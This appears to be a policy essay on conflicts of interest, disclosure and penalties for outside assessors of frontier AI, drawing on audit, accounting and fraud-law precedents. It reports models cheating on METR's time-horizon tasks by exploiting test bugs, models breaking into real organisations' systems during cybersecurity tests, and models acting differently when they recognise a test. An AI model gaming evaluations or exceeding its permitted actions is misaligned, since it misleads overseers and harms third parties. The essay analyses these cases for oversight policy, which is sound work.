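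This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because who paid for the audit was not randomly assigned. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose customers pay. A factory may also have fixed its worst problems by the second visit, which would make a returning team look lenient. Still, Short and Toffel reached similar conclusions in their review of the wider literature on outside monitors. Monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client, could sell it other services, or face more competition.

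### When a reputation is worth protecting

Assessors can reply that their business depends on trust, so they would be foolish to risk it for one client. This argument can be written as

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is what the assessor gains from one falsely favourable report, *L* is the future profit it would lose if the truth came out, and *p* is the detection probability, the chance that somebody discovers the false certificate and acts on it. If the left side is larger, honesty pays.

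Suppose an assessor earns $2 million of its $5 million annual revenue from one developer, and all its work is equally profitable. Suppose also that an honest report would certainly lose that client, and that discovery of a false one would close the firm at once. By lying, the assessor would protect 40% of its future profit but risk losing all of its future profit. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if the probability of detection is above 40%.

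Under these assumptions, reputation keeps an assessor honest only if the probability of detection exceeds the client's share of the assessor's profit. That threshold is 2% with 50 equal clients and 33% with three. Reputation can't keep an assessor with only one client honest, because it would lose all its profit by telling the truth.

Slow discovery makes this worse. If the assessor applies a 10% annual discount rate, a loss five years away counts for about 62% of an immediate one, and the necessary detection probability rises from 40% to about 64%. If discovery takes ten years, even certain discovery isn't enough.

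These assumptions are pessimistic because clients don't always leave after a bad report. If the developer had only a 50% chance of leaving, the threshold would fall from 40% to 20%. Legal penalties also increase what an assessor would lose if a false report were discovered, and some assessors would report honestly even if they lost money by doing so. But the formula covers only a single false report, and an assessor that has lied once may have to lie again to stay consistent.

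Roland Strausz's *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005) models a certifier that can take bribes but loses buyers' trust if they find out. In the model, the certifier stays honest only if its price is high enough that the prospect of future profit makes a bribe unattractive. That price may be higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge. The market also tends towards a single certifier, because one with more business has more to lose if it is caught. These results conflict with the aims of governments that want cheap audits and many assessors.

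Bennett and colleagues cite theories in which a monopoly produces less corruption than two competing firms. But a monopolist whose certificates everyone must buy may lose little business when it makes a mistake. Duflo and colleagues note that, without government oversight, even very concentrated American markets have failed to keep reporting reliable.

The reputation argument also depends on clients leaving an assessor who is found to be lenient. In Gujarat, an auditor could gain clients by becoming known for leniency, because the plants hired their own auditors. If developers hire assessors only to satisfy a legal requirement, they may not mind that outsiders distrust the certificate, as long as the regulator accepts it. Even in Gujarat, though, Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

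### The position of AI assessors

Assessors of frontier AI have few possible clients. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. On the assumptions above, an assessor with its work split equally among six developers would need a detection probability of more than about 17%. It is hard to know whether the real probability is higher. Even after someone uses a capability that the assessor missed, people may be unable to show that a competent test would have found it.

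An assessor can depend on developers without taking a fee from them. METR, for example, has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations but does use free model access and computing credits from them. Credits can affect the results directly, because an assessor that had to pay full price might make 50 attempts at a task instead of 200. A non-profit that lost its access to unreleased models would also have trouble justifying its funding to donors. In the formula, the gain from a favourable report includes this continued access as well as any fee.

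Developers normally read the findings before publication. Brundage and colleagues think developers should be able to correct factual errors. This is reasonable because an assessor can misunderstand a system it has used for only three weeks. But this review also lets developers argue over tone and emphasis, and an assessor that resists every change may have reason to wonder whether it will get early access to the next model.

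Staff also move between developers and assessors. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and so did Miles Brundage before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes the auditing of frontier AI. Former developer staff know where to look for problems, and some leave a developer to criticise it more freely. An assessor's employee who hopes to join a developer, which may pay much more, is probably a greater worry, because that employee has a personal reason to be lenient even if the assessor is financially independent. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, though long ones would shrink an already small pool of experts.

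Assessors also have some power over developers. A developer that dropped a well-known assessor after a critical report might attract more attention than the report did, and it would have few alternatives. METR has published weaknesses that it found inside Anthropic. No one seems to have compared AI assessors' reports with independent repeats of their assessments, as Duflo and colleagues did for pollution audits, so there is no good estimate of whether, or how much, dependence on developers has distorted the findings so far.

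### Changing who chooses and who pays

The main proposals remove different parts of the developer's influence.

| Reform | What it takes away from the developer | What the developer can still do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on result-based fees | Paying more for a good result | Replace a strict assessor | It leaves the main incentive in place |
| Rotation | A long, comfortable relationship | Choose a lenient successor | Each new team has to learn the systems |
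| Pooled funding | Control over the fee | Choose the assessor, unless someone else assigns one | Somebody has to set the fees and collect the money |
| Central assignment | The choice of assessor | Be unhelpful, or offer the assessor other work | The assigned assessor may lack the right skills or the developer's trust |

A ban on result-based fees is the easiest remedy to write into law, and the FRONTIER Act would include one for its compliance audits. It rules out the crudest arrangement, a bonus for passing, but an assessor on a flat fee may still lose next year's contract over an unfavourable report. New York's fixed prices didn't stop garages from competing on leniency. Brundage and colleagues go further and call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor.

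Rotation did not prevent false readings in Gujarat, where auditors invented them even with the three-year limit in force. A plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. The factory audits suggest that fresh teams find more, so rotation may still help if someone other than the developer picks the successor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in fields where an auditor must work hard to learn a client's affairs. Frontier AI is probably one of these fields, since an assessor may need weeks to understand a developer's internal tools.

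Central assignment removes the developer's choice of assessor, and the Gujarat results support it as part of a package of reforms. They also suggest that assigned assessors can keep private clients without losing all the benefit, because firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly at their assigned plants. An AI scheme would need stronger rules on access than Gujarat did, because a developer can give an unwelcome assessor slow answers and an inconvenient interface, whereas a plant can't easily make its chimney harder to measure.

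The need for expertise is a serious objection to assigning assessors at random. Any certified team could measure particles from a boiler, but an expert on cyberattacks may not be able to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, so a purely random draw would sometimes produce a poor assessment. The assigning body could instead draw from a list of qualified assessors in each speciality, though the choice wouldn't be very random if a list had only two names.

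Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A developer can reasonably object to giving its model's internals to an assessor it didn't choose, particularly one that also works for a competitor. The assigning body could vet everyone on the list and let the developer object to an assessor over a specific conflict or security problem. The body would have to rule on those objections itself, because a developer might make up security problems to avoid strict assessors.

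Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could audit governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. Auditors have reason to compete on quality when a public body chooses them, and to be lenient when the audited company does. But many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting work, which gives them conflicts of interest, and public tendering is slow. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees. They based their advice on the arrangements that nine industries use, but did not measure how well those arrangements work.

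Assignment fits well with pooled funding, because a developer that pays its assigned assessor directly can still delay the fee or dispute the bill. Under a pooled scheme, developers would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or computing power, into a fund that pays the assessors. The levy has to be compulsory because one large developer could otherwise threaten to withdraw much of the money. The fund should also cover computing costs, or assessors will still need computing credits from developers.

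Whoever runs the fund has to set the fee carefully. The Gujarat fee was almost double the old average, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly used up most or all of the increase. A flat fee has an additional danger in AI, because an assessor paid the same for two days of prompting as for two weeks can save money by stopping early. A shorter search will usually find fewer dangerous capabilities, so the cheapest test is also the one the developer would like best, even though the developer neither chose nor paid the assessor.

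## How a certificate can understate risk without a false sentence

An assessor who stops a test early can still truthfully report what it found. Several other choices lower the reported risk, and an oath does little to prevent them, because a literally true statement isn't perjury even if it misleads. Suppose again that a thorough test of a model finds 52 successes in 200 attempts, or 26%, and the release limit is 20%. Every sentence in the middle column below could be true of that model.

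| Choice | True sentence in the report | What the reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | "The model succeeded in 9% of attempts to attack phones." | It succeeded in 26% of attempts to attack web servers |
| Weak elicitation | "The model succeeded in 11% of attempts." | The assessor gave it one prompt and no tools |
| Earlier version | "The March version succeeded in 15% of attempts." | The public will get the June version |
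| Excluded runs | "The model succeeded in 32 of 180 valid attempts." | The assessor discarded 20 successes |
| Averaging | "Across two tasks, the model succeeded in 17.5% of attempts." | The separate rates were 26% and 9% |
| Late threshold | "The result is below the developer's limit of 30%." | The limit was 20% until the result arrived |
| Vague wording | "The model succeeded only occasionally." | "Occasionally" means 52 times in 200 |
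| Redaction | "The model stayed below 20% under the conditions in Annex B." | The developer removed Annex B, which sets a two-minute time limit |
| Omitted limits on access | "We found no way round the safety filters." | The assessor had three days and a cap on queries |

Most of these choices can be innocent. An assessor may test the March version because the June one doesn't exist yet, and nobody can test every kind of attack. Reporting the success rate per attempt is also a choice, and it can make a model look safer than it would be in practice. If attempts are independent and users can tell when one has worked, a 26% success rate gives someone who tries ten times about a 95% chance of at least one success. A rate of 32 in 180 gives them about an 86% chance. An honest assessor can also sign a wrong result because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

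### Discarding 20 successes

Suppose the assessor decides that 20 of the 52 successes are invalid and removes those runs altogether. That leaves 32 successes in 180 attempts, or 17.8%, and the model passes. Removing 16 would have been enough, since 36 out of 184 is 19.6%.

The assessor may be right to exclude those 20 runs. Perhaps somebody left the solution in a folder the model could open, and the model copied it. Copying doesn't show that the model could have found the solution unaided, so counting those runs as successes would overstate the danger.

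But the assessor should check the 148 failures just as carefully. A failure is also invalid if the computer crashed halfway through the attempt. Removing only 20 such failures would raise the rate back to 32 out of 160, or 20%, and the model could not be released. Assessors who examine only unwelcome results will tend to find faults only there, even if they are honest.

An exclusion is easier to trust if the assessor wrote the rule before seeing any results, and if the person applying it couldn't see which runs had succeeded. The best remedy is usually to fix the fault and repeat the affected runs. If the testing period has ended, the report can give all three rates: 26% counting the 20 runs as successes, 17.8% excluding them and 16% counting them as failures. It should also give the reason for each exclusion, the date of the rule, and how many failed runs the assessor checked and how many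 were removed under it, so that a regulator can check the assessor's use of the word "valid".

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

A real measurement in June 2026 depended even more heavily on this kind of decision. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating (exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out) more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

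| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not the neutral compromise it may seem. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

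Each treatment can be reasonably defended. A model that cheats hasn't done the task as set, so counting the attempt as a failure makes sense if the aim is to measure honest programming. But some of the cheating took skill, as when a model extracted hidden information about how METR would score the task. In a test of hacking ability, an assessor who discarded such runs might remove the most worrying evidence.

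METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. A certificate that gave only the 11.3-hour estimate "under our standard method" would have been true, and few readers would have thought to ask about the other two. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

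METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. It understood that they were checking for confidential information, and it said their review hadn't changed its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

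### What published reports leave out

Many evaluation reports have told readers much less. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered each of nine topics. They found that:

- 3 of the 20 covered how the evaluators were chosen, conflicts of interest or contract terms, and even these mostly discussed people hired for comparison with the model;
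- 7 described the evaluators' resources, such as access to the model, computing power and time, and none of the seven earned full marks;
- 4 disclosed whether the report had gone through peer review or a similar quality check;
- none stated what changes to the model or its use would make the findings out of date.

By contrast, 18 reports acknowledged some limitations, though ten did so only minimally. Quality also varied within companies. The average scores of Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 points.

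These scores measure how thorough the reporting was, not how well the tests were run. A report could earn full marks on the review criterion by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The sample is also small, and its newest report dates from February 2025. Still, a reader would need the missing facts to spot weak elicitation or tight limits on access. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues checked, only two required or recommended reporting the evaluators' access and resources, so most of the omissions probably broke no rule.

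Readers need to know what resources an evaluation had, including time. Irregular, a company that tests frontier models for their developers, gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for its evaluations in its post *Addressing Recent Incidents*. A certificate that left this out could lead readers to assume a much longer search.

METR's more recent reviews state their limits prominently, but they also show that redactions alone are a poor guide to quality. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. It also discloses that the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. A certificate that mentioned only the absence of redactions would make this review look more thorough than it was.

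A second METR review, published in November, drew on far more evidence and had many more redactions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR's wider assessment used staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

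Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't judge whether they justify each redaction. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on redacted information, so readers at least knew that something was missing.

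Anthropic has since loosened its terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that METR staff working inside the company could publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact some material, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

### Break-ins during outside tests

A report can also leave out what went wrong during the test. In 2026, models from several developers broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the test computers connected.

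| Developer | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | Earliest in April | 23–24 July, in its own review | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access; later, also faults in the models' behaviour |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September | Its July search had missed some transcripts |
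| Meta | No date in its statement | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September, after a press report | No damage, so no need for a public announcement |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's own account dates one to January and others to April.

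Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, identified three incidents within a day or so, and published its findings six days later. It had been slow to notice the break-ins, but not to report them. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone there knew about them between April and July, although Anthropic accepts that closer monitoring could have caught them sooner.

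Anthropic's July report nevertheless understated the problem. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the fourth incident in a set that its earlier search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In July, Anthropic had also described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

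Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources who said a Meta AI model had changed another company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident after that report (Fortune, 2026). In the statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta acknowledged that the model exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service but didn't mention any changes. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's disclosure "very brief and vague".

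Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Irregular had told Google about them about seven weeks earlier. Google said it had notified the authorities and made sure the three affected companies knew. Its stated reason for not telling the public was that its models had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays a Guardian report. Google may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity, but there is no public evidence of that. Whatever the reason, nobody reading about Gemini's safety in August could have learned of the break-ins from Google.

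Irregular's account, published in August, doesn't say how many incidents there were in total. It describes the companies' disclosures as "not materially separate incidents", saying they had the same underlying cause, a single test scenario. But Anthropic had described three different scenarios. Irregular said such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it didn't give the number of simulations, so readers can't turn that rate into a count. It also reported "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached". Irregular's customers are the AI developers, but the models had broken into other organisations. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, thought this sentence was probably true as intended but could mislead because of where it appeared.

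Irregular also wrote in the post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google didn't comment until September, though Irregular later said it had told the affected developers in late July. Irregular's reasons aren't public. It may not have counted Google as relevant to the incident it was describing, or a confidentiality agreement may have stopped it from hinting at another customer. Still, a reader in August would reasonably have concluded that every affected developer had come forward.

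The delays also made the cause harder to understand. Constantin points out that four companies losing control of four models would suggest a problem with the models' capabilities, while one faulty test environment suggests a problem with a supplier. Anthropic's later analysis shows that the models' behaviour still matters, but separate announcements over seven weeks hid how much the incidents had in common.

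Fuller disclosure was possible. The Record contrasts Irregular's post with one that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published the same month about unsanctioned activity in its own tests. The institute named the models, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and promised an independent review. A certificate could require the same information and the date the assessor told the developer about the incidents.

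### What "knowingly" leaves unpunished

Most of these omissions would be hard to punish under laws that excuse reasonable good-faith statements, as California's SB 53 does, or that forbid only knowing misrepresentations and omissions, as the FRONTIER Act would for IVOs.

The signer of the certificate that gives 32 successes in 180 valid attempts can say they sincerely believed the 20 discarded runs were invalid, and no one can disprove that from the numbers alone. A ban on knowing omissions helps more, because the signer knew about those runs, though they could still call them immaterial.

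Weak elicitation is harder still to punish, because the assessor never sees the higher success rate that stronger elicitation would have produced. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the prosecutor would have to show that the assessor suspected the truth and avoided confirming it, rather than running out of time. A rule that punishes only knowing falsehoods therefore gives a lenient assessor a reason to test less thoroughly.

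Dropping the requirement altogether would also do harm. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol can't all be close to the truth. If assessors were liable for every wrong number, however careful they had been, METR might sensibly have published none of them, or used wording too vague to disprove. Anthropic had to correct both the count and the explanation in its July report. A law that punished those mistakes would have encouraged it to wait until September, or to say nothing until a journalist found out.

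A reasonable compromise would set different standards for facts and judgements. Assessors can count attempts, record model versions and list excluded runs with little room for honest disagreement. A law could therefore penalise careless errors and omissions in that information, as the EU AI Act does when developers negligently give regulators misleading answers. For judgements, such as whether a run was valid, it could still require proof that the assessor knew the judgement was wrong. An assessor who discarded 20 successes for a bad reason might escape punishment, but anyone reading the certificate would see that 20 successes had been excluded.

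## Penalties, the chance of being caught, and insiders who report

A ban on false statements deters only people who expect to lose by breaking it. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a false certificate pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is the gain from the falsehood, *p* is again the detection probability and *F* is the penalty.

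Suppose the developer whose model measured 26% against a limit of 20% publishes a rate of 16%, and gains $20 million by releasing on time instead of spending months on new safeguards. A single penalty of $1 million can't deter the developer, who would come out $19 million ahead even if certain to be caught. The $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for repeat violations makes little difference. If the penalty is $1 million a day and the false statement stands for 180 days, the total is $180 million. Lying then pays only if the chance of being caught is below 20/180, or about 11%.

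A weakness of daily penalties is that quick detection keeps them small. If somebody exposes the false rate on day 15, the developer owes $15 million and keeps $5 million of its gain. Early exposure might also force it to withdraw the model, but by then it may have won the customers it wanted.

A law can close this gap by making the developer repay the gain (*G*) in addition to paying the fine (*F*). Lying is then profitable only when (1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *F*, where *p* is the probability of detection. With repayment, the 180-day penalty deters lying once the detection probability passes 10%, while a single $1 million fine does so only above 95%. With repayment but no fine, lying never has an expected loss, because a developer that is caught is no worse off than if it had been honest.

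All these thresholds depend on the assumption that an on-time release is worth $20 million. If it were worth $200 million, the developer would still gain by lying even if it were certain to be caught and faced 180 days of penalties, unless it also had to repay.

In the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, but real offenders don't seem to treat the two as equal. Becker noted that they appeared to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, and Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), also found that certainty deters more than severity. Most of that evidence concerns ordinary crime. A company with a legal department may weigh the risk more dispassionately, but its managers may also dismiss a 5% risk as something that won't happen to them.

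### What the assessor stands to lose

An assessor that attests falsely usually gains by keeping a client, and its main loss may be its licence. If one developer accounts for $2 million of the assessor's $5 million in expected future profit, the threshold chance of being caught is 40%. The threshold was the same when only the assessor's reputation was at stake, but the loss no longer depends on clients deciding to leave.

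Adding a $5 million fine would halve the threshold to 20% if the firm could pay it. A firm that has just lost its licence may not have the money, and raising a fine beyond what the firm can pay adds no deterrence.

The developer can also share its gain with the assessor. With $20 million at stake, it could offer an extra $4 million of consulting work, paid in advance. The assessor would then gain $6 million by lying and risk only $5 million, so losing the licence wouldn't deter it even if discovery were certain. A penalty much larger than the assessor's fee may still be too small to deter lying if the developer can afford to pay more for a favourable result.

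| Sanction | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the firm | A regulator can scale it to the gain | The person who lied may pay nothing |
| Personal liability | It reaches whoever decided to sign | The employer or an insurer may cover the cost |
| Loss of licence | It can hurt a firm with few assets | It doesn't affect developers, which need no licence |
| Repayment | It can apply without proof of intent | It can't deter by itself |
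| Criminal charges | Nobody else can serve a prison sentence | The prosecutor must prove what the signer knew |

### Executives who signed false accounts

The best-known personal certifications in American business come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the law's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the violation is willful, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

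The first chief executive to stand trial under the provision avoided these heavy maximum penalties. Richard Scrushy ran HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five who had been finance chief, and several testified that he had directed the fraud. He said they had hidden it from him. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof in civil cases, held him responsible and ordered him to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion.

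Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but not that he knew they were false. An AI developer's chief executive could likewise claim not to have known that the results of a test run by a team three levels down were false. Since Scrushy's case, prosecutors have seldom relied on the certification crime and tend to charge ordinary securities fraud, which also carries long sentences.

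The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which handles civil enforcement, has had an easier time recovering executives' pay. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the two certifying executives must return any bonuses, other incentive pay and profits from selling the company's stock that they received in the year after the misleading report. A federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) that they owe this money even if the misconduct wasn't theirs.

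The amounts have varied widely. In 2007 William McGuire, the former head of UnitedHealth, agreed to a settlement over backdated stock options that the SEC valued at $468 million, of which only $7 million was a civil penalty. It was the first settlement with an individual under the repayment rule. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud at his company.

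No-fault repayment would suit AI because it avoids disputes over what an executive knew. A law could require senior staff to return bonuses tied to a model's release if the safety certificate behind it turned out to be materially wrong. The law would need to define clearly what triggers repayment, because AI has no established equivalent of a company formally correcting its published accounts.

### Cybersecurity certificates in New York

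Banks, insurers and other financial companies that New York licenses must certify each year that they follow the state's cybersecurity rules. These certificates resemble AI safety reports more than company accounts do, because they concern technical safeguards that few outsiders can inspect.

In 2021 and 2022 the state's Department of Financial Services reached at least five settlements that covered improper certifications. National Securities paid $3 million, the insurers First Unum and Paul Revere $1.8 million, Carnival $5 million, EyeMed $4.5 million and Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million. These payments totaled $44.3 million, but Robinhood's also covered serious failings in its controls against money laundering. The other four averaged about $3.6 million.

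The companies paid the settlements, which imposed no penalty on the people who had signed the certifications. The department needed to show only that a company had certified compliance while lacking a required safeguard, and didn't have to prove that anyone had lied. One such safeguard was multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

In four of the five cases, the department's investigation followed a break-in at the company. A company with equally poor security that was never attacked could keep filing false certificates unless a routine examination exposed them, as happened at Robinhood. AI safety has a similar problem, and waiting for an attacker to show that a model was more dangerous than certified would risk serious harm.

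Since 2024 New York has required both the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security to sign. A company that hasn't materially complied can instead file a signed acknowledgement of where it fell short and when it will fix the problem. This gives a signer with doubts a lawful alternative to lying or missing the deadline. An AI law could give the same option to a developer whose tests were incomplete.

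### A share for the person who sues

The False Claims Act, a federal law from the Civil War, raises both the penalty and the chance of detection. Anyone who knowingly obtains federal money through a false claim owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret at first while the Department of Justice investigates. If the department takes over the case and wins or settles, the whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If the department declines the case and the whistleblower wins or settles without it, the share is 25% to 30%.

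"Knowingly" has a broader meaning here than in the perjury statute. It includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and requires no proof of intent to defraud. An assessor who trusted the faulty grading script after an ordinary check would probably be safe, but one who ignored a colleague's warnings about it might not be. The Act also covers people who cause someone else to submit a false claim, so it could reach an assessor whose certificate helped a developer sell a model to a federal agency.

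Suppose the agency paid $10 million for the model and got nothing of value. Triple damages would be $30 million, so a developer with $20 million to gain from lying would still profit on average if the chance of being caught were below about 67%. The larger effect may be to raise that chance, because an insider who exposed the lie could earn between $4.5 million and $7.5 million if the government took over the case.

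The Department of Justice has applied the Act to cybersecurity promises since it announced an initiative on them in 2021. The department's announcements of five settlements give these figures:

| Company and year | What the government alleged | Settlement | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidehouse and Nan McKay, 2024 | They didn't complete required security tests before a rent-relief website opened | $11.3 million | $1.9 million |
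| MORSECORP, 2025 | It left a false security score on file | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | Defence work took place on a system without required security controls | $8.4 million | $1.5 million |
| Illumina, 2025 | It sold genetic sequencing systems without an adequate security programme | $9.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, 2025 | It submitted a security score for an environment that didn't exist | $875,000 | $201,250 |

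MORSECORP, a defence contractor, comes closest to the AI example. In January 2021 it told the Defense Department that its own security scored 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. The company didn't correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The consultant's finding didn't help the Defense Department until an insider sued.

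In the rent-relief case, the website went live in New York in June 2021 and closed about 12 hours later, after applicants' personal information had appeared on the internet. The two contractors acknowledged that they hadn't completed the tests required before launch.

The law protects federal money, so it wouldn't cover a false AI safety certificate that only a private hospital or a state regulator relied on. The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if the government knowingly keeps paying despite a violation, this is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. An agency that wants a false certificate to be treated as material should therefore require the certificate in the contract and be ready to stop payment.

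### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors, whose job was to check the accounts, brought only 10% to light, and the SEC 7%.

Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. They exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can sue under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in other industries. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, and its staff may have better evidence of false bills. But without a reward, employees have strong reasons to stay quiet. Of the named employees who spoke up, 82% said they had lost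 their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

The study covers only exposed frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate the share that stays hidden. The firm's clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. The economists concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. If false AI certificates had the same chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million to deter a $20 million gain.

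Cheating in an AI safety evaluation is probably less likely to be caught than accounting fraud. Company accounts leave bank records, and investors who lose money look for someone to blame. If an assessor leaves out a batch of 200 test attempts because the results were unwelcome, perhaps only a few of its staff and some engineers at the developer will know, so detection depends almost entirely on one of them reporting it.

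### The gap around assessors' staff

California and Illinois both prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. Both require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported.

Two law firms disagree about how much the Illinois law adds to California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the anonymous reporting channel, the monthly updates and the quarterly summaries for directors as improvements. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the Illinois provisions closely track California's. Wilson Sonsini seems to be right about these three features, since SB 53 already requires them. Illinois does let covered employees use the attorney general's existing hotline for workplace rights.

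California gives employees a stronger remedy than Illinois does. According to Wilson Sonsini, covered employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, while the Illinois law rules out private suits. An Illinois employee would have to rely on the attorney general or on the state's general whistleblower law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Connecticut modeled its protections on California's, and its ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026.

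Neither firm describes any protection for an outside assessor's staff. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against its own employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An assessor's employee may do the same work, but for a different employer, so SB 53 wouldn't help her if the assessor fired her for telling the attorney general about the missing batch. California's general whistleblower law might, because it protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government.

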